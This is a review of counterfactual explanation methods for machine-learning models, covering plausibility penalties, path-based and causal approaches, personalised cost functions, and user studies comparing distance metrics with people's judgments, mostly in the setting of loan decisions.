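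Poyiadzi and colleagues also point out that the model is less reliable in regions with little data, so a customer who follows advice into one may get the loan and then default.

Joshua Williams and colleagues, in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, trace the problem to an assumption built into squared L2 distance. For a linear model, minimising this distance together with a squared output error is equivalent to assuming that counterfactuals are normally distributed around the applicant, regardless of where the real population lies. The most likely counterfactuals can therefore lie where there are almost no real people.

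### Penalising outliers

One remedy is to add the distance to the nearest training example, as Dandl and colleagues did. But a gap that is normal among rare cases, such as very high earners, would be suspicious among typical ones. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing how crowded a candidate's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

LOF(x′) = average over the k nearest neighbours n of density(n) / density(x′)

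A point's density is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. Each distance counts as at least the neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, which stops very close points from dominating. With k = 1, a candidate 6 away from its nearest neighbour has a local outlier factor (LOF) of 3 if that neighbour is 2 away from its own nearest neighbour. If the neighbour is also 6 away from its own nearest neighbour, the LOF is 1, which means the candidate is no more isolated than its neighbour.

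Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, add this factor to the squared Mahalanobis distance:

cost = (Mahalanobis distance from x to x′)² + λ · LOF(x′)

The Mahalanobis term penalises unusual combinations of changes, and the LOF term penalises counterfactuals that are outliers. Exact minimisation was too slow, so Kanamori and colleagues replaced the squared Mahalanobis distance with an L1 version and fixed k at 1. Finding the nearest neighbour among N people still requires about N² constraints.

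Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, cut this number to about 2N, which for 200 people means 400 instead of 40,000. They report faster solutions of similar quality, although they explained only ten rejected applications for each dataset and model. Their largest reference group was 200 people, from a dataset of about 10,000. DACE therefore measures plausibility against a small sample, so an ordinary person may look like an outlier if the sample includes nobody similar.

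*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) compares DACE with FOCUS and reports two further limits of DACE. In every setting, DACE returned counterfactuals for only some of the test cases, and it could not handle large tree-based models. Lucic and colleagues found that lowering λ produced more counterfactuals but weakened the check on outliers.

### Paths through the data

A low LOF makes the destination plausible, but the applicant may still be unable to reach it. FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, therefore measures the length of a route through the data and makes sparse regions expensive to cross. It works in five steps:

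1. Treat each person in the training data as a point, and link every pair whose distance is at most ε.
2. Remove the links that represent impossible changes, such as from an older person to a younger one.
3. Give each remaining link a length equal to the ordinary distance multiplied by −log p, where p is the estimated density of people at its midpoint.
4. Select as possible destinations the people whom the model approves with enough confidence and who are in a dense enough region.
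5. Find the shortest route from the applicant to any of them.

Suppose one approved person is at a distance of 4 from the applicant, across a region with a density of 0.01, and another is at a distance of 10, across a region with a density of 0.5. Multiplying each distance by the negative natural log of the density gives path lengths of 4 × 4.6 = 18.4 and 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. FACE therefore chooses the second person, although she is much less like the applicant.

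The result depends heavily on ε, the longest permitted link. In one toy example, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with ε at 0.25, a good one at 0.35 and a bad one at 0.80, though they also linked each point to more neighbours as they raised ε. Long links can cross a gap in the data, particularly when the program checks the density only at the midpoint. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers a stricter rule, which requires sufficient density at every point along a link, and a looser one based on the average density. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the improbability of every small segment of the route.

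People with unusual circumstances may get no advice. *DCFO* (2025) reports that FACE failed to produce valid counterfactuals for outliers, partly because isolated points often have no path through dense regions of the data to other points. A bank that used FACE could similarly get no valid counterfactual for an applicant unlike its past customers, even if a small raise would change the model's decision.

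A more basic doubt is whether a person could follow such a route. Each point on it represents a different person, and nobody in the data has necessarily moved from one point to the next. A chain of people with steadily higher salaries does not show that any one person can raise their salary in those steps. Poyiadzi and colleagues left comparing these routes with real changes in people's lives to future work.

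### Links to correctly classified cases

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a counterfactual reflects something the model learned from data or an accident of its decision boundary. It calls a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same output without crossing the boundary. A counterfactual in an isolated region of approvals that contains no real approved applicant is not justified.

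A program can only approximate a continuous path, so the method uses a chain of sampled points, each less than ε from the next. To examine one case, it finds the closest correctly classified training case with the other output and samples many points within that distance. It then groups the sampled points that have the other output according to which ones chains can link. Finally, it extends the search outwards to see whether any groups not yet connected to a training case connect to one further away.

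The table gives their results for two artificial or public datasets and one on reoffending. The last column covers only the riskiest cases, in which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and shows the range across three existing search methods.

| Data and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified | Justified answers in the riskiest cases |
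|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

Laugel and colleagues conclude that existing methods are vulnerable. On a small set of iris measurements, the share of justified counterfactuals fell to 63%. But on the housing and reoffending data, the methods did clearly better than a random choice among nearby counterfactuals, which would be justified at most 75% of the time in these cases.

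Justification also does not make a counterfactual plausible. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces an unjustified counterfactual, because the inputs it approves all lie on one side of a flat boundary and a straight line connects any of them to a real approved applicant. With such a model, a counterfactual that made a patient three metres taller would still count as justified. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments in which adversarial examples appeared to be justified.

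### Drawing the person and the counterfactual together

Williams and colleagues replace the assumption they criticise. They treat the applicant and her counterfactual as two correlated draws from the same population. If the population follows a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix C, the input distance becomes

(x′ − c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x′ − c), where c = αx + (1 − α)μ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the counterfactual should resemble the applicant. The formula is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a point between the applicant and the average person. That point moves toward the applicant as α approaches 1. At α = 0, the applicant's features have no effect, and the search is for a typical approved person.

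This is not even a semi-metric, because an applicant who differs from the average has a nonzero distance from herself. Suppose she earns €50,000, the average is €32,000 and α is 0.8. The point c then has a salary of €46,400, so before the bank's decision is considered, a small pay cut gives a lower distance than no change. The cut would make her more typical, but few people would accept it as advice.

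Williams and colleagues used their distance metric in several existing methods. The table shows results for two of them on two credit datasets. "Neighbours" is the share of the five nearest real cases that have the desired label, and "idle changes" is the average number of features that the person could change back without losing the desired output.

| Data | Method and distance | L2 distance from the original | Neighbours | Idle changes |
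|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Wachter, L2 | 0.069 | 11% | 1.8 |
| | Wachter, joint sampling | 0.078 | 19% | 6.9 |
| | FACE, L2 | 1.054 | 73% | 13.9 |
| | FACE, joint sampling | 1.172 | 99% | 16.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Wachter, L2 | 0.006 | 29% | 7.6 |
| | Wachter, joint sampling | 0.010 | 34% | 7.2 |
| | FACE, L2 | 0.625 | 99% | 8.2 |
| | FACE, joint sampling | 0.668 | 100% | 8.4 |

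The new distance moved the counterfactuals towards real cases with the desired label, but the choice of method had a much larger effect. FACE's counterfactuals were about 15 times as far from the original as Wachter's on the home equity data, and about 100 times as far on the other dataset.

The closest possible input would have no idle changes. Even Wachter's method with L2 averaged several on one dataset, so its search evidently overshot or settled on a more distant input. On the home equity data, the new distance raised the number of idle changes from 1.8 to 6.9. Williams and colleagues explain that the data vary mostly in a direction that barely affects the model, so the search had to combine many small changes in other directions. An applicant would have trouble telling from the result which changes mattered.

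### Changes that cause other changes

None of these distances distinguishes correlation from causation. If training raises salaries, an applicant who completes a course can expect a raise as well, so the distance should not count the raise as a separate effort.

Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues (2021) use a structural causal model, which gives each feature an equation containing the features that directly cause it and a background cause that stands for everything else. As Fatemi and colleagues describe the method, it first calculates the applicant's background causes from her current features, then sets one or more features to new values and recalculates every feature that depends on them. It searches for the least demanding intervention that would lead the model to approve her. The search may have to try every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

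An invented example shows how this differs from finding the nearest point. An applicant's score is 1.2 short of approval. The score rises by 0.2 for each extra €1,000 of salary and for each year of training. Each year of training also raises her salary by €5,000. The distance metric counts one year of training as 1 and €5,000 of salary as 1.

| Option | L1 distance | Cost of the intervention | Change in background causes |
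|---|---|---|---|
| A €6,000 raise without training | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A year of training, which brings a €5,000 raise | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest approved point is the one she reaches with a €6,000 raise. One year of training would add 0.2 to her score directly and 1 through her salary, which is enough to close the gap. A search that ignores causes leaves out the effect on salary, so it ranks training as a poor choice that would take six years. Training is the easier intervention, even though it takes her further from where she started than the raise does.

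Fatemi and colleagues propose a compromise based on *backtracking*, which leaves every causal equation intact and asks how the background causes would have had to differ. They minimise

d(x, x′) + λ · d(u, u′), subject to the model giving the desired output

where u and u′ are the background causes before and after the change. In the example, with L1 for both terms, the raise costs 1.2 + 1.2λ and the training costs 2 + λ. Training wins if λ is above 4. The background cause of training rises by one year, while that of salary stays the same because the training explains the raise. (Fatemi and colleagues use L2 for the background causes, which would favour a mixture.)

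Intervention and backtracking each fit part of Lewis's account. An intervention leaves the past as it was but suspends the law that normally determines the salary, while backtracking preserves the laws and changes earlier facts. A drawback of using backtracking as advice is that a background cause may include talent, luck or family connections, which the applicant can't choose.

Fatemi and colleagues tested their method on a 24-year-old woman in the German credit data whom the model rated a high risk. They assumed that gender and age affect the loan amount, which in turn affects the repayment period. The monthly payments below leave out interest.

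| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest input, and also the cheapest intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Backtracking compromise, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| Backtracking compromise, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Background causes only | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

They argue that the compromise is more actionable because it raises the monthly payment less than the shorter loan does. But by that measure the last row is even better, because its payment is closest to the original $90. They reject it for changing too many features. That row would also require her to borrow over a third less and be three years older. Their comparison leaves out the amount she needs to borrow, although that is presumably why she applied.

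They also prove that, in a linear setting, their method can find an input at least as close as Karimi's at the same distance in background causes. But the proof sets the cost of an intervention equal to the distance between the original and the final input. In the training example, that cost would include the raise that follows from the applicant's course, which would remove the main advantage of counting interventions.

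All of this requires a causal model. Fatemi and colleagues assume that its equations are known, that no hidden factor affects several features at once, and that each set of features corresponds to exactly one set of background causes. When they added noise to the coefficients in the equation for the loan amount, three runs gave amounts from $3,572 to $3,839, close to the original result. They did not test a causal diagram with a missing or reversed arrow, which is the more likely error for a bank.

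### What the person can and will change

A causal model can show what follows from a change, but not whether the person can make it. Most methods handle this with rules. In FACE, the bank can remove links between people of different sexes, and an applicant who doesn't want a divorce can also have the links that would require one removed. Williams and colleagues keep a feature fixed by making it perfectly correlated with its original value. They calculate a new credit score from the features that cause it.

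Rules of this kind classify changes as possible or impossible, but most changes are possible, though hard. FACE also lets users specify how hard each change is for them, for example that changing jobs is twice as hard as changing marital status. To use these ratings, it has to rebuild its whole graph, whereas adding a rule only requires deleting links.

Scaling by the median absolute deviation (MAD) sets each feature's weight from the population, so the same change counts equally for every applicant. If the applicant in the training example cares for small children, a year of training might be three times as hard for her as for others. The €6,000 raise, at a distance of 1.2, would then be much better advice than the training, at 3, but nothing in her loan application would show this.

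*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) addresses how to find out people's preferences. Its comparison with FACE shows that methods that return a finished profile also leave out the order of the changes. The researchers had to apply FACE's changes in random order to calculate their cost, but order matters if, for example, someone has to take a course before getting a raise.

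Even a distance metric that accurately reflects how hard each feature is to change can miss how a change affects the rest of a person's life. Williams and colleagues, drawing on work by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020), give the example of advice to take a better-paid job. The raise satisfies the bank, but the applicant's present job may come with better health insurance. The model has no feature for insurance, so no distance between its inputs can measure that loss.

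### Realistic advice or an accurate picture of the model

A plausibility term makes a counterfactual describe the population as well as the model's nearest boundary. The reader then can't tell which of the two determined the answer.

With the DACE cost, this can easily hide a fault. Suppose the bank's model still counts pets in an applicant's favour, and she already has more pets than almost anyone in the data. Two more pets would get her approved, at a distance of 0.5 and an LOF of 10. A raise would also work, at a distance of 1.2 and an LOF of 1.2. DACE's simplified cost is the distance plus λ times the LOF, so it favours the pets if λ is below about 0.08 and the raise if λ is higher. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for one credit dataset and to 1 for another. With these invented figures, the explanation would reveal the fault at 0.01 but not at 1.

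The case for leaving plausibility out is strongest when someone wants to check or challenge the model. For example, a bank that never sees the counterfactual about pets won't know to check for invented pets. Barocas and colleagues add that emphasising the easiest features to change may hide the model's reliance on characteristics that nobody can change.

Relying on past data can also reproduce past exclusion. If a bank has rarely lent to people from the applicant's district, the data contain few approved customers like her. Every nearby approval may then look like an outlier, and FACE may find no route. She would get no advice, or advice that is harder to follow than what someone from another district would get, even though the model might approve both after the same raise.

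The case for a plausibility term is strongest when someone intends to act on the explanation. A rejected applicant can't use advice that no one can follow, and the model's output for an impossible person is unreliable anyway. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician who receives an explanation that no existing medical case supports, which they consider useless and possibly very dangerous. They also object that a counterfactual caused by a quirk of the decision boundary provides no knowledge about the world. This objection matters less to an engineer, who may be looking for such quirks.

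Laugel and colleagues argued in 2019 that no satisfactory method yet produced explanations faithful to both the classifier and the real data without access to the model's training. They considered training examples necessary for the time being, but noted that people who write explanations often don't have them. More data would make the plausibility term more accurate but would not remove the conflict between being faithful to the classifier and being faithful to the data. An explanation restricted to realistic cases cannot reveal odd behavior that occurs only in regions of the data with no real people.

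Keeping the objectives separate, as Dandl and colleagues do, conceals less because the applicant or an auditor can see both the nearby but odd counterfactual and the more distant, ordinary one. A bank could also run the search twice, without restrictions for its engineers and with them for its customers. Customers would still depend on the bank to disclose the unrestricted result if it showed that the decision was unfair.

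## How people judge counterfactuals, compared with the metrics

The distances used for counterfactuals rest on guesses about what people find easy, realistic or useful, and few researchers have checked those guesses. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey which found that only 7% of papers on counterfactuals had compared competing methods on users.

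The studies that do exist measure several different outcomes:

- Satisfaction is how good a person says an explanation is.
- Understanding is what the person knows about the model afterwards, such as which features matter or what it will output for a new input.
- Task performance is how well the person does at something the explanation should help with.
- Willingness to act is how ready the person is to make the suggested change.

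A distance metric may predict one response to a counterfactual but not another. For example, a loan applicant may find "you needed to earn €5,000 more" a clear and satisfying explanation but have no intention of changing jobs.

### Ratings of 85 counterfactuals

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven common metrics with people's ratings. They used three public datasets, in which a model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, or whether a patient has heart disease. They generated all the counterfactuals with one method, which looks for inputs near both the original and a typical case of the desired class. It succeeded for 42% to 50% of the test cases, depending on the dataset. From these counterfactuals they chose 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity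 and 25 about heart disease.

The analysis covers 167 people recruited online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were positively correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality score.

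| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the original input |
| Closeness | Average L1 distance to the five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the desired class, multiplied by a second model's |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
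| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features the changed ones account for |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307), and it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six metrics all had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust score doesn't use the original input, so it is high when a counterfactual lies well inside its new class, however far it is from that input.

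The near-zero correlations are partly due to opposite patterns in different datasets cancelling out. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the quality score. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52) with several ratings, and they interpret this as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlations were significant.

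These interpretations depend on the direction of the rating scale. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers meant better explanations. The paper does not say whether the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the signs of the correlations mean the opposite, and people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with high trust scores. The published averages appear to use the original scale, since understandability has the lowest average of the five qualities (1.87) and would otherwise be the worst rated. In either case, the overall correlations are weak and the results differ between datasets.

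The ratings also provide little evidence of willingness to act. Nobody can change the smell of a mushroom, and the questionnaire had no question about whether anyone could or would make a change.

### Why combining the metrics did not help

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether several metrics together capture quality even if no single one does. They trained five types of model to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. They scored the predictions with a cross-validated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse.

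The average R² was −0.47 for random forests, −0.89 for a nearest-neighbour method, −1.25 for linear regression and −1.87 for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The fifth type of model often failed to produce a solution. Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, with an average R² of 0.07. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics lowered the best score. The 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts and likely reflects some luck.

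Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't capture what people care about and that each adds little to the others. The small sample could also explain their results. In each round of cross-validation, a model learned from 20 to 24 counterfactuals and predicted the ratings of the remaining five or six. With so few examples, each extra metric makes the model more likely to fit noise in the data.

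According to its power calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a combination of metrics that explained at least 40% of the variation in ratings. Detecting one that explained 30% would have taken about 42 counterfactuals per dataset, and detecting one that explained 15% would have taken about 89. For single metrics within a dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. The paper argues that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use anyway, which is reasonable for a metric meant to replace asking people.

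Noise in the ratings also limits how well any metric could correlate with them. Individual raters agreed little with each other, and the average ratings were only modestly reliable. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.71. The quality scores also varied little within each dataset, with a spread of only about 0.2 on the four-point scale. Adding a second method for generating explanations might have produced explanations that varied more in quality. The raters were members of the public, and doctors might judge the heart disease explanations differently.

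The study is therefore good evidence against using any of these metrics in place of human ratings, but much weaker evidence that the metrics contain no useful information.

### What goes with satisfaction

People's ratings of specific qualities, such as feasibility, predict their satisfaction with a counterfactual much better than computed metrics do. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used 30 counterfactual scenarios that 206 people had rated for satisfaction and seven qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility and trust (the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome). Without those two, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

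That figure isn't comparable with the results for computed metrics, because the same people supplied both the predictors and the outcome. Someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it highly on everything. Domnich and colleagues show what a better metric would need to measure, but a program can't calculate feasibility for an applicant from her application alone.

The complexity ratings collected by Domnich and colleagues give a reason for caution about sparsity. Raters used a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and these ratings were almost unrelated to the main pattern in the others. They take this as a sign that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. But satisfied raters mostly chose values near 0, while dissatisfied ones more often chose either extreme, and a linear correlation can't detect that kind of relationship. A metric that always rewards fewer changes would then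 improve an explanation that is too complex and worsen one that is already too simple. Domnich and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred explanations that gave several causes for everyday events.

Satisfaction and trust also do not always rise with understanding. In a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not make people significantly better at predicting the system's outputs. In a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, participants predicted a model's outputs better after seeing counterfactuals but did not reliably trust it more.

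### Learning from the closest counterfactual

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measured task performance with an online game. Players look after a pack of aliens and choose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed it, up to six per plant. The pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the meal is. Players have to discover that more of plant 2 helps, but only if the meal also has one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect.

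The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen instead to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual to each meal, and the other saw plausible counterfactuals, which in this study had to be meals from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn more from the plausible ones, because they would see what meals in the data looked like.

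The result was the opposite. The closest group's packs grew larger as the game went on, and the difference in how the two groups' packs developed was significant (p = 0.017) but small. Averaged over all rounds, the groups did not differ significantly. Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The gap appeared in rounds 11 and 12. The test statistics printed for these two rounds seem to be swapped, because each fits the other round's p-value and effect size. Once they are switched back, the difference in round 12 is large and would remain significant after correcting for tests on 12 rounds, but the difference in round 11 would not. The finding therefore depends heavily on the last round of the game.

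The closest counterfactuals apparently improved players' performance without improving their ability to explain the rule or their opinion of the feedback. When asked which plants mattered, players in the closest group judged 2.9 of the five correctly on average, compared with 3.2 in the plausible group, and the difference was not significant. The groups also gave similar answers on whether the feedback had helped them, whether they could use it and whether it would help others.

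Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility didn't help because newcomers to an alien world don't know which meals are normal there. Larger differences from the player's own meal may also have been harder to understand. This fits Freiesleben's argument for the closest input, that it contains no unnecessary changes. If a player's only mistake was too little of plant 2, the closest counterfactual can change that plant alone. A meal from the training data may also change plants 1 and 3, and the player can't tell that those changes had no effect.

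The game leaves out most of what makes loan advice hard to follow. Players can change any plant freely, and changing one doesn't affect the others. The closest counterfactual's advantage in helping people learn how a model works may therefore not carry over to helping them decide what to do after a loan is refused.

### Whether people would follow the advice

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, surveyed 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants entered 16 facts about themselves, such as their education and whether they used Facebook, and received a rejection from a fictional lender. They then rated five sets of suggested changes, each based on someone in a pool of 4,057 profiles who earned enough to qualify. One set changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest L1 distance, and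 three were random.

Whether participants accepted the suggestions did not correlate with distance. Their willingness to act on them was highest at the smallest distance and about the same at all larger distances. A lender would therefore have reason to look for the closest counterfactual, but if it can't offer that one, the second closest would be no better than a distant one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as showing that people rated close and sparse counterfactuals poorly, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

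In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 online workers imagined 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two ways to get each one approved. One option was always closer by plain L1 distance, with each feature divided by its range. The other was closer by a weighted distance, whose weights the researchers set by how hard they thought each feature was to change.

Participants chose the option with the smaller plain distance 64% of the time, and the one with fewer changed features 69% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues present this as a failure of both metrics, since guessing would be right half the time. But their own weighted distance did worse, matching participants' choices 36% of the time. Participants' comments explain why. One, for example, would rather switch from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, but the fixed weights were set as if people preferred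 the reverse.

The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. The researchers recruited 43 people, of whom 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices between pairs of options. The researchers fitted these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature i a strength β and assumes that

P(prefers changing feature i to feature j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

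If one feature has a strength of 1 and another has a strength of 0, the person prefers to change the first 73% of the time. Features that people are reluctant to change have low strengths, so the distance weights each feature by the negative of its strength, −β, rescaled.

In the second interview, participants chose 15 times between an option that was closer by their personal weights and one that was closer by plain distance. They chose the personally weighted option 80.2% of the time on average, and 31 of the 41 did so at least 70% of the time. In another ten choices, participants showed no preference for round numbers, such as a salary of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29.

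In the remaining nine scenarios, the interviewer looked for limits by making the preferred option more demanding step by step until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant would not consider any credit score above 780, because reaching one would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raises of more than 20% because they would require a new job. A weighted distance can't represent a limit like this, because it lets an easy change in one feature compensate for an impossible change in another.

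Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP) model. It first discards every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that she will choose the remaining option with the smallest personal distance. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by increasing her salary by 12% of the salary range or by reducing the amount she borrows by 10% of the loan range. The smaller loan is closer in plain distance. If her weights are 0.1 for salary and 0.4 for the loan, the personal distances are 0.012 for the raise and 0.04 for the smaller loan, so AWP predicts that she will choose the raise. If the raise is more than she thinks she can get, AWP discards it and predicts that she will choose the smaller loan.

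The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, or 84%. Choudhury and colleagues tested it only on scenarios in which both options were within the person's limits, so the figure measures the personal weights and not the combined model. With 32 choices, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 93%. The choices also came from the same study that suggested the model, which they acknowledge may have inflated the result. Their claim of a 34% improvement over plain distance appears to compare the 84% with the roughly 63% from the pilot, which used different people and scenarios.

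Personal weights are also less precise than they look. Adding the same number to every strength leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only the differences between strengths. Weights of 1 and 2 fit the choices exactly as well as weights of 11 and 12, but the first pair makes one feature twice as hard to change as the other, while the second makes it only slightly harder. The researchers' rescaling sets this ratio by convention. The ratio matters whenever an applicant weighs a small change in a hard feature against a large change in an easy one.

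*An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether popular cost functions meet minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Bradley-Terry methods did best, but only when language models supplied many more comparisons than people had. The added comparisons may give a better estimate of what is hard for people in general, but not of what is hard for a particular applicant.

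### How people edit images themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactuals instead of judging them. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. They told the students the correct digit and the network's mistake, and asked for changes that would help the network label the image correctly. They told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a smaller pilot, five people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

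The researchers compared people's edits with the results of four search methods. Min-Edit is Wachter's method, CEM and VLK add terms that keep the image realistic, and Revise searches inside a generative model. On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK under both L1 and L2. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of these three methods. Revise made larger changes than people under L1 and changes of about the same size under L2.

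The researchers averaged the students' versions to get one human edit per image. Averaging can't have created the difference, because the average image is never farther from the original than the students' versions are on average. But it may have made the human edits look more typical by smoothing out individual strokes. The table shows three of the measures of how well the edited digits fit the desired class. Higher is better in every column.

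| Source of the edit | Network's confidence | Usefulness as training examples | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 42.7 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 43.2 | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 49.3 | 0.08 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 45.8 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 50.1 | 0.06 |

People's edits had by far the highest confidence, measured with random parts of the network switched off. But they were only slightly better than VLK's as training examples, and both VLK and Revise had better outlier scores. In a separate comparison based on the network's gradients, people's edits were the most similar to typical members of the desired class, for both digits and doodles. For example, when the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that found a counterfactual made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

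Revise changed the digits about as much as people did, but the network's confidence was far lower for Revise's results than for people's. The size of a change evidently doesn't determine whether it resembles one a person would make.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals closer to typical examples, but they measured what people drew and did not ask which explanation was better. The task may also have encouraged large edits. It is hard to make faint changes to many pixels with a pen and an eraser. The published procedure also mentions no feedback from the network, so students could not tell when they had changed enough and may have drawn a clear digit to be sure the network would recognise it.

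### Which disagreements the outcomes explain

In the alien game, the closest counterfactuals improved players' performance but not their satisfaction or their ability to name the important plants. This is the clearest evidence that choosing counterfactuals by distance can improve one outcome without improving another, because all the measurements came from the same players, so differences in audience or material can't explain the result. However, 74 players are too few to rule out a small effect on the survey answers.

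Different aims may also explain why people learned more from small changes in the game but made large changes when correcting digits. A player wants to know what was wrong with her own meal, and extra changes make that harder to tell. A student correcting a digit wants the program to recognize a 5, which is more likely if the digit looks like a typical 5. But this explanation is a guess, because the two studies used very different inputs and neither measured the other's outcome.

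Van der Waa's participants gained satisfaction without understanding, while Wang and Yin's gained understanding without trust. Measuring understanding separately from satisfaction or trust shows that either can improve alone, but it doesn't explain why the two studies differed or predict which will improve.

Distance hardly mattered to the Japanese participants, but personal distance predicted most of the American participants' choices, even though both studies asked about acting on advice after a loan rejection. Personal differences could explain this gap. Suppose half of all applicants find it hard to change jobs and easy to borrow less, and the other half find the reverse. Plain distance may then be unrelated to their average willingness to act, even though each applicant consistently avoids what is hard for her. Limits on what people will consider could also explain the flat part of the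 Japanese result, if nearly every suggestion beyond the closest exceeded them. Tominaga and colleagues used the same weights for everyone, so their comparison of distances can't test either idea.

The difference between the mushroom and obesity datasets is the hardest to explain. Diversity correlated negatively with quality in one dataset and positively in the other, even though the same people answered the same questions about counterfactuals from the same method. Liedeker and colleagues point out that the mushroom model chooses between two classes and the obesity model between seven. But the heart disease model also has two classes, and its counterfactuals showed no clear pattern.
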